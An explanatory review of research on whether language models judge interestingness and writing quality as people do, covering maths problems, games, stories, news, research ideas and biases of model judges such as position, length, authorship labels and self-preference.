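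## Do models find the same things interesting as people do?

Models broadly agree with people about which mathematics problems are interesting, as Mishra, Machino and colleagues found in *A Matter of Interest* (2025). They agree less about individual stories, news items and research ideas, and tend to miss how much people's tastes differ. There is no objectively correct rating of how interesting something is, so researchers compare a model's ratings with people's ratings, or with things people do, such as citing a paper.

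### What makes something interesting?

In the 1960s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne studied how people react to irregular patterns and linked interest to novelty, complexity and incongruity (parts that don't seem to belong together). These properties explain why a vanishing river is more interesting than a post office, but not why a page of advanced physics bores most people even though it is new and complex to them.

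Paul Silvia, another psychologist, argues that interest depends on two quick judgments: whether something seems new or complex, and whether one feels able to understand it. In one of Silvia's experiments, people found an abstract poem more interesting after a hint about its meaning. This account fits research on written texts, which psychologists have found more interesting when they are novel and complex, and also when they are coherent and concrete, according to *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024). Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025), in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, add that a gap in people's knowledge makes them curious when it seems relevant to them.

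The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expressed a similar idea mathematically. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an observer who tries to store everything it sees in as little memory as possible. Any pattern the observer recognises saves memory, because a short rule can replace a long list. Interest is then the rate at which the observer is learning to save memory:

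interest ∝ memory saved by learning ÷ time

For example, suppose a reader studies three strings of 100 digits for a minute each. The third consists of the square numbers written one after another (1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on), which the reader notices only after a while. The amounts of memory, in digits, might be:

| String | Needed at first | Needed after a minute | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 100 | 100 | 0 |
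| 7777777… | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1491625364964… | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The random digits are boring because they have no pattern to learn, and the sevens are boring because the reader has already learned theirs. Schmidhuber's own examples of these two cases are a screen of white noise and a dark room. The squares are interesting only for a while, and only to some readers. Neither someone who spots the rule at once nor a child who has never heard of square numbers learns anything by studying the string.

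If this is right, the probability a model assigns to a string can't measure how interesting it is, because a string of random digits is highly improbable and still dull. A good judge of interest would have to estimate how much a particular reader could learn. Schmidhuber deliberately left other rewards out of the theory, so it doesn't explain why people care more about a pattern in their own medical records than about one in a stranger's. He also supported it with illustrations rather than experiments on people.

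### Mathematics problems

Programs that look for new mathematics need a way to choose what to explore. Douglas Lenat's AM, from 1976, and later programs such as Graffiti, HR and GT used hand-written rules for judging what was interesting. Some programs needed hundreds of these rules, which made them hard to extend to new areas of mathematics. Language models might replace the rules, but only if their judgments of what is interesting resemble mathematicians' judgments.

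Mishra and colleagues tested this with 63 people recruited online and 12 models, using 18 problems mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. Each person thought about ten of the problems for at least a minute each, then rated how interesting and difficult each problem was from 0 to 100. Each model rated every problem 20 times.

The researchers compared average ratings using R², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other can predict. R² for interest between models and people ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers repeatedly split the people into two random halves, R² between the halves averaged 0.72.

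The best models therefore agreed with the whole group about as well as one half of the group agreed with the other. Closer agreement was still possible, because averaging ratings from only half the group leaves more random error than averaging them all. By a standard correction, a judge who knew people's true average ratings would have an R² of about 0.92 with the full sample.

With only 18 problems, all these figures are uncertain, and the range for the human halves was 0.53 to 0.87. One problem was "What is 28 + 13?", which the researchers included to catch careless participants. Almost any judge would rate it dull, and one or two such easy cases can raise R² considerably in a set this small. Eight of the other problems were altered versions of another eight, so the set was less varied than its size suggests.

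Models also seem to confuse interest with difficulty. R² between ratings of interest and difficulty was 0.47 for the average person, 0.86 for GPT-5, and 0.90 or more for o3, DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models. In the theories above, difficulty makes a problem more interesting only as long as the reader has some hope of understanding it. Part of the gap between people and models may be statistical, because each person rated a problem once, while each model's 20 ratings were averaged, which reduces random error and so strengthens the correlation.

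### Do models capture differences in taste?

A model can match people's average rating without reflecting their range of opinion. If half of people rate a problem at 20 and half at 80, a model that always rates it at 50 has the right average but matches no one's rating. Mishra and colleagues therefore also calculated how far, on average, a model's ratings would have to move to match the distribution of people's ratings, which is 30 points in this example.

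Two halves of the human group differed by 9.5 points. The closest model, Mistral 7B, differed from people by 12.4 points, and the other 11 models by 15.6 to 21.9. Mistral 7B is small and fairly old, and its result may not reflect any understanding of different tastes. That result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a lower temperature, Mistral 7B's difference from people rose to 19.0 points.

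Mixing the answers of several models came closer to people's answers. The best combination, of three Mistral models and o3, was 9.1 points from people. The researchers chose it from thousands of combinations, but they found a similar distance when they chose combinations using some of the problems and tested them on the rest.

The second group of participants was 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They rated problems that the contest's organisers had shortlisted in earlier years, but most problems got only one or two ratings, too few to compare with models. When the competitors explained why a problem was interesting, they most often said that its statement was simple and elegant, that its solution needed no sophisticated techniques, or that its solution was elegant.

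Before rating any problems, the competitors had said how important 11 such qualities were to them in general. Their answers to each question ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers to each. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people and models generally disagree about why problems are interesting. But the evidence mainly shows that each model's answers vary less than people's, which is unsurprising when one model answers 50 times and 48 different people answer once each.

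### Problems that models wrote

Mishra and colleagues also asked Mistral 7B, a Qwen reasoning model and o3 to write 30 interesting competition problems each. Twelve of Mistral's problems were invalid, for example because they contradicted themselves or had no correct answer. Thirty new participants rated 24 of the valid ones without knowing where they came from. The average ratings were 59 for Mistral's problems, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen's, and chance could easily produce differences this small. The highest-rated problem, with 83 points, asked for how many four-digit numbers the digits in odd positions have the same sum as the digits in even positions.

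People evidently found some of these problems interesting, but the researchers didn't mix in problems written by humans, so it is unclear which kind would have interested people more.

Models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would like. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings (R² = 0.11). The models that had agreed best with people about the first set of problems did no better than the others here. One possible reason is that the problems models write differ from the ones people write. Another is that these 24 problems were all fairly similar in quality, with nothing as dull as 28 + 13. If the second reason is right, models can separate dull problems from interesting ones but are much worse at choosing between two good ones, and a teacher or researcher would need them to make that choice.

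### Games

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, avoided the problem of a small sample by using 121 board games, most of them new, that varied the rules of noughts and crosses. In one, players needed four in a row on a seven-by-seven board, but the first player could win only with a diagonal row. About 20 people rated how fun each game would be, without playing it, and each model rated it 20 times.

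Models that answered immediately matched people's ratings poorly. Those that reasoned first did better, but newer models weren't consistently better than older ones. They improved more steadily at judging who would win. On 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, the R² between the models' judgments and that result rose from 0.50 for o1 to 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. People scored 0.62, so GPT-5 judged fairness better than they did, but this also made its answers less similar to people's than o3's were.

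Collins and colleagues examined the written reasoning of six models and found that nearly all of it mentioned how challenging a game was and how much strategy it allowed. The models varied more in how often they considered the game's balance (48 to 86 per cent of the time) and its length (53 to 91 per cent). They may have disagreed about what makes a game fun, as well as about how fun each game was. Three reasoning models almost always compared the new game with a familiar one such as Connect 4, but imagined playing the new game only 11 to 41 per cent of the time.

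### Stories and news

Models are better at ranking sources of stories than at judging single stories. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, had models rate 1,056 short stories for qualities including surprise and how engaging they were. Most of the stories came from older story-writing programs, and the models were small by today's standards. The models' average ratings for each program agreed closely with people's, but their ratings of individual stories agreed only moderately or weakly. Averaging over many stories cancels out random mistakes, so a judge can rank authors reliably even if its ratings of single stories are unreliable.

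Agreement between models doesn't show that they agree with people. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), three models rated stories for qualities such as surprise and originality. Their ratings were very consistent with one another, but this may be because models trained on similar text share the same preferences.

Models may also be better at judging how believable a story is than how much people enjoy it. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) compared model judges with people who had taken part in interactive stories. It reports that the two groups agreed more on whether the plot was plausible than on whether the episode felt worth continuing. The model judges had only read a transcript, so they may have lacked information that the participants had.

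Training a model on readers' opinions may help it judge stories more as people do. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes NovelCritique, a fairly small model that Yang and Jin trained on readers' reviews of books. Its ratings of book-length stories matched people's ratings more closely than did those of GPT-4o, a much more general model.

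Even experts disagree about which news is interesting. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025), three of the researchers rated the newsworthiness of 75 possible stories about the use of AI in journalism from 1 to 5. Their agreement was only slightly to moderately better than chance. Five OpenAI models' ratings had correlations of 0.23 to 0.52 with the researchers' average ratings, and the models usually gave higher scores than the researchers did.

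The researchers then had o3 search for stories for a week, and a reporter who covers the subject rated 20 of its finds. The reporter agreed with about half of o3's ratings of 4 or 5. The model overrated vague descriptions such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which the reporter couldn't use without concrete details. It also tended to underrate practical effects in newsrooms compared with technical novelty. This only partly fits the theories of interest, because the model rated novelty highly but gave too little weight to whether the reader could do anything with the story.

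Another approach is to learn from editors' decisions instead of asking for ratings. *NewsHomepages* (2025) used the layout of news sites' homepages, where editors give the most prominent positions to the stories they consider most important. Models trained on these layouts ranked policies from San Francisco's city government by newsworthiness. Of the journalists shown the results, 81 per cent were impressed and said they would consider using such a system. This measures the system's appeal to journalists, who might still have ranked the policies differently.

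### Which research ideas are worth pursuing?

A research idea can be interesting even if it doesn't work, so judging how interesting it is differs from predicting its results. Gu and Krenn had GPT-4 write ideas for joint projects, each tailored to a particular scientist. At the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 of these ideas from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). The average rating was 2.40 and the most common was 1, but a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or a 5.

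GPT-4o could partly predict which ideas the scientists would like. It compared pairs of ideas, given information such as the titles of the scientists' recent papers, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking. The ranking separated ideas rated 4 or 5 from the rest with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the older GPT-3.5. A small neural network trained on the scientists' ratings scored 0.63 using facts such as how often papers mentioned the concepts involved, but not the text of the ideas. These signals are weak but could save time, since 49 per cent of the network's top five ideas and 46 per cent of GPT-4o's had high ratings, about twice the share in the whole set.

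The scientists gave lower ratings to ideas built on popular, highly cited concepts, as one would expect if novelty matters. They also gave lower ratings to ideas that combined their work with a distant field, perhaps because such ideas were harder to understand or less relevant to their research.

Gu and Krenn asked seven PhD students to write ideas for six of the group leaders, with ten minutes for each and no internet access. The students' ideas were rated 2.47 on average, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4's and 2.58 for those of the newer GPT-5.2. Chance could explain these differences, and students with more time might have done better.

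Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of ratings. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They then used reinforcement learning to train models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. As in the earlier test with pairs of AI research ideas, a model had to pick the right paper in both orders to score, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The table gives results for their best model, built from Qwen3-30B, on these pairs and on other measures of what people value.

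| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent on the first test without this training, and the difference between its score and the trained model's could easily be due to chance. The trained model's improvement also remained when the two papers were linked to the same academic, so it hadn't simply learned to favour famous authors or universities. The model had apparently learned something about what researchers value, though a fashionable topic can raise all four measures at once.

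Citations are a doubtful measure of interest. In Gu and Krenn's experiment, ideas that combined concepts with high predicted citations had an average rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for ideas that combined random concepts. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but it provides no evidence that ideas with higher predicted citations are more interesting. Papers often get cited because they provide a useful tool or belong to a crowded field. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first.

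They then trained a model to propose ideas, rewarding it when a smaller version of the trained judge preferred them. Three leading models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. When an ordinary model served as the judge during training, the figure was 73 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the judge having learned from citations. No scientists rated these ideas, so the training may have taught the model to write ideas that other models prefer.

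## Can models tell good writing from bad?

A text can be interesting but badly written, so researchers ask about writing quality separately. Because the standard is again agreement among readers, how well a model does depends on which readers the researchers choose and how much those readers agree.

### How far readers agree

Trained writers agree fairly well with one another about good writing, while ordinary readers agree only slightly more than they would by chance. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing programmes at American universities. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf and Haruki Murakami, in passages of 200 to 450 words. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) followed the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's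 work.

The writers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. The researchers also recruited 131 college-educated lay readers online to judge the same pairs. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured agreement between judges with kappa, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

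kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The experts agreed with each other about writing quality more than the lay readers did. Kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts and between 0.07 and 0.22 for the lay readers. If judges choose each option half the time, they agree on 50 per cent of pairs by chance. These kappas would then mean that two experts agree on about 70 to 84 per cent of pairs, and two lay readers on about 54 to 61 per cent.

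In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often the majority thought the human passage was better written.

| | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Against models with instructions and samples (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Against fine-tuned GPT-4o (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% |

The paper's abstract says that lay readers consistently preferred AI writing, but the 44 per cent in the first round could easily be due to chance. They showed a clear preference only after fine-tuning. The experts reversed their preference, and also their judgement of which passage was closer to the original author's style. They chose the human passage as closer in 72 per cent of pairs in the first round and the model's in 81 per cent in the second. The rounds differed in their models and authors, but that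 probably doesn't explain such a large reversal. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrases that had put the experts off.

Experts and lay readers also gave different reasons. Lay readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow, so they seem to have relied partly on processing fluency. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view and particular images, and often two of them singled out the same detail. But after learning that a model had written some of the passages they preferred, one expert admitted having looked mainly for readability.

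The experts may have agreed more closely because they share the taste of American writing programmes, rather than because they are better at recognising quality. They had similar training, and they wrote the human passages. A model's score depends heavily on which readers it is compared with. In the first round, the experts' majority and the lay majority must have disagreed on at least 38.7 per cent of the pairs (82.7 minus 44.0), so a model that always sided with the experts' majority would have agreed with the lay majority at most 61.3 per cent of the time.

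### Choosing between two competent texts

Models are good at spotting a text with an obvious fault, but much less reliable at choosing the better of two competent texts. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tests this with 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, including fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising. Twenty models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed those with serious mistakes in grammar or fact. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the test if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

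The researchers tested three kinds of judge. A standard reward model reads a text and produces a single number. A reasoning reward model writes an analysis before giving its verdict. The third is a general-purpose model that the researchers asked to choose the better text. They counted a judge as right if it preferred the same text as the annotators.

| | Average, both languages | Best result on English |
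|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models (4) | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| General models as judges (14) | 53.9% | 68.7% |
| Reasoning reward models (3) | about 65% | 81.8% |

Standard reward models can score 95 per cent on an older test that mostly involves spotting unsafe answers, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. The researchers conclude that these models have mainly learned to detect errors. If a reward model can't tell a lively story from a competent but predictable one, training on its scores won't teach a model to write lively stories.

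The abstract gives 81.8 per cent as the accuracy of reasoning reward models in general, but only one scored that high, and only on English. Their six results ranged from 50.3 to 81.8 per cent. Writing an analysis first isn't enough to make a model judge accurately, since the weakest of these models scored close to chance on Chinese. General-purpose models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than other general-purpose models.

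Despite the low averages, some models showed some real ability. Random guessing on the 1,200 English pairs would usually give a score between 47 and 53 per cent, and the best standard reward model and the best general model scored well above that range. The best general model was ByteDance's own Doubao-1.5-Pro, which had also written some of the texts.

The researchers describe large swings between genres, with scores from 18.2 to 81.8 per cent, as a sign that models rely on superficial cues. The evidence for this is weak. Both extremes occur in Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores are multiples of one eleventh. This suggests that the test had only about 11 pairs of Chinese poems, so a single pair could change a model's score by nine points.

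It is also unclear how well people would do, because *Beyond Correctness* doesn't report how often a new reader would agree with the annotators' choice. Two lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment would have agreed on roughly 54 to 61 per cent of pairs, so the average model judge may not be much worse than an ordinary reader. But the texts were different, and the pairs in *Beyond Correctness* should be easier because the annotators had scored one text clearly higher.

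The researchers didn't fully remove the effect of length either. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, which could have helped or misled a judge that favours long texts. Because models wrote all the texts, the test can't show whether a judge would recognise better writing by a person.

A newer model also fell short of experts on a related task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals about AI safety. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, while other human researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77 per cent. The test included only pairs on which the researchers had strong opinions, so people should find them easier to judge than most. A proposal's quality depends on the research idea as well as the writing.

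### Does it matter who wrote it?

People and models both judge a passage more favourably if they think a person wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2026) studied this in *The Human-Authorship Halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. They took 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write a rival to each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two passages better matched a named style, such as "Cockney" or "Sonnet". A judge could therefore choose a passage without thinking it better written.

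Some judges saw the passages without author labels, some with correct labels, and some with swapped labels. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Labeling GPT-4's passages as human-written rather than AI-written raised the rate at which people chose them by 13.7 points and the rate at which models chose them by 34.3 points. Models chose GPT-4's passages 19.6 points less often with correct labels than with no labels, and 14.7 points more often when the labels were swapped.

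The original labels also named Queneau, so judges might have been responding to a famous name. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment on models with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with labels that described the AI as award-winning. The effect was about as large each time. It was smaller, at 25.8 points, when 14 models judged passages written by the same 14 models.

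Haverals and Martin think models learned this bias from people, through their training text and the human preferences used in post-training. This could explain why people and models lean the same way, but not why the effect is larger in models. The difference may come partly from making them choose between two passages. When the passages seem almost equally good, a slight preference for human authors is enough to decide the choice. The 556 people had different tastes and probably varied in how carefully they read, which would make their choices more random and hide some of the label's effect. Models were fairly consistent when they repeated a comparison. The label may therefore have changed models' assessments of the passages less than the 34.3-point effect suggests. Rating each passage separately would help show how much the assessments changed.

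Relying on a label that says whether a person or an AI wrote a passage can be reasonable. Someone who can't tell which passage sounds more Cockney might sensibly guess that a person knows the dialect better than a program does. But that is a judgement about authors in general, and researchers who use a model as a judge usually want an assessment of the text, which they can get by hiding the author's identity. Without labels, the models chose the human and AI passages about equally often, so they showed no general preference for machine-written text. People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages.

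The researchers ran these tests between April and June 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

### Do a model's reasons explain its ratings?

Models can explain why a passage is good, but the qualities they praise don't always affect their ratings. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, compared the two by having DeepSeek-R1 rate texts from 1 to 10 and write out its reasoning. For the best texts, it praised skill, depth, a distinctive voice and precise word choice.

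Moëll then took passages by five famous novelists and rewrote each in six ways, to see which changes lowered the model's rating. These are the average losses over five runs:

| Change to the passage | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Simpler words | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Short sentences of even length | 1.99 |
| Neutral voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

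Simpler words had the smallest effect, although the model often praised writers' vocabulary. The effects of voice and structure were about six or seven times as large, though Moëll calls the difference an order of magnitude. In a single run, a second model, Qwen's QwQ, lowered its scores by 0.40 points for simpler words and 4.50 for a neutral voice.

These numbers don't directly show how much weight a model gives to each quality, because some rewrites changed far more than others. Toni Morrison's "124 was spiteful" became "124 was mean" in the version with simpler words, but "The house at 124 was haunted" in the version with a neutral voice, which also changes the rhythm and removes the surprise of calling a house spiteful. A fairer test would make changes that readers consider equally damaging, but Moëll didn't ask readers to rate the passages. People, too, might care little about a few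 simpler words.

The model may also have recognised the passages. When Moëll had it rate the openings of five well-known novels, it named the author or the book in its reasoning about four of them. Changing a few words leaves a famous opening recognisable, so the author's reputation could have kept the rating high. But reputation can't fully explain the ratings, because they fell by more than half when Moëll made all the changes together.

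The model's reasons had some value too. It particularly emphasized skill, and changing sentence structure, which Moëll treats as a sign of skill, affected its ratings more than any other single change. Its ratings also reflected differences between writers. Putting a passage by Virginia Woolf into a neutral voice lowered its rating by 5.7 points, but the same change lowered the rating of a passage by George Orwell, who wrote in a plainer style, by only 0.4.

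In another part of the study, the model sorted 30 texts into six groups, from literary fiction and magazine journalism down to social media and anonymous forum posts. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. This is limited evidence that it can judge prose, because forum posts and novels also differ in format and subject, which a model could recognise instead. But the model didn't simply reward difficult writing. It rated the news reports well below the fiction, even though they were the hardest to read according to standard formulas.

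Each text's rating was also stable, typically varying by about a third of a point between runs. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ ranked the 30 texts similarly, with a correlation of 0.81. Stable ratings can still be wrong, but consistent errors are easier to measure and correct than random ones.

### Order, length and a model's own work

Model judges have three well-known biases. They can favour a text because of its position in the prompt, because it is long, or because they wrote it themselves. Researchers measure each bias by changing the feature that shouldn't matter, or by comparing the model's choices with independent readers' choices.

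To measure order bias, researchers show the judge each pair of texts twice, in opposite orders. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs. It chooses the same text both times in 70 pairs, whichever text comes first in 25, and whichever comes second in 5. Its choice therefore changes in 30 pairs, but some of these changes may be random, because a judge may choose at random between texts it finds equally good. Random choices should favour the two positions equally. This judge chooses the first text in 120 of its 200 answers (70 + 50), or 60 per cent, which is ten points above the 50 per cent expected without order bias.

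Researchers can correct for this position bias by counting only the verdicts that stay the same when the two texts are swapped, and treating the rest as ties. This requires judging every pair twice and still leaves 30 pairs without a winner. Showing each pair once in a random order, as Haverals and Martin did, takes half as many judgments. The bias then cancels out on average, but it can still decide individual comparisons. The bias is also strongest when the texts give the judge little other reason to choose between them. A judge may therefore look unbiased on pairs with an obvious winner and still strongly prefer one position when it compares two good stories.

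Length is harder to deal with, because a longer text may really be better. One test is to pad a text with repetition and see whether the judge's rating rises. Another is to estimate from many comparisons how much a difference in length affects the judge's choices:

log-odds of choosing text A = advantage of A at equal length + b × (length of A − length of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of choosing A and the chance of choosing B, and b measures how strongly length affects the choice. Suppose a judge prefers one model's stories to a rival's 60 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If those stories are 200 words longer and each extra 100 words adds 0.1, length accounts for 0.2. That leaves 0.21, so the judge would prefer the stories about 55 per cent of the time if the lengths were equal.

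This correction can go too far. If one model writes longer stories because it develops its characters more fully, the formula may count some of that merit as bias. Tests that pad a text with repetition avoid this problem, because the repetition adds nothing of value. People have a similar bias toward length, as shown by the experiment in which readers trusted longer explanations.

To measure a model's preference for its own work, researchers need somebody else's opinion of the same texts:

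self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own text − share in which independent readers prefer that text

If a model chooses its own stories 75 per cent of the time and readers choose them 60 per cent of the time, the model has a self-preference of 15 percentage points. If readers also choose them 75 per cent of the time, the model has no self-preference, because the stories are better by the readers' standard.

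In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. But this bias can be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models with different trained characters judged the same stories and only slightly favoured those by models from their own family or with their own character. A judge's character did affect its scores, so replacing one judge with another may remove a small bias but introduce different preferences.

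A model may prefer its own work because it fails to recognise why somebody else's is better, rather than out of favouritism. Even the newest models fall short of people on some professional tasks. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

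In an earlier round of tests described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and showed it many examples of Epoch's style. It packed in so much information that the result was hard to read, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. A model that thinks crowded charts are better will draw one and then prefer it to the designer's, even if it doesn't know who drew either. It would also prefer a crowded chart by another model or a person.

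How to correct the bias depends on its cause. If a model recognises and favours its own work, researchers can use a judge from another developer. If the model has poor taste, switching helps only if the other judge has better taste, and models trained on similar text may have the same faults. A panel of models has the same limitation. To detect a fault that all the judges share, researchers need people to judge at least a sample of the texts, and trained writers and ordinary readers may disagree.
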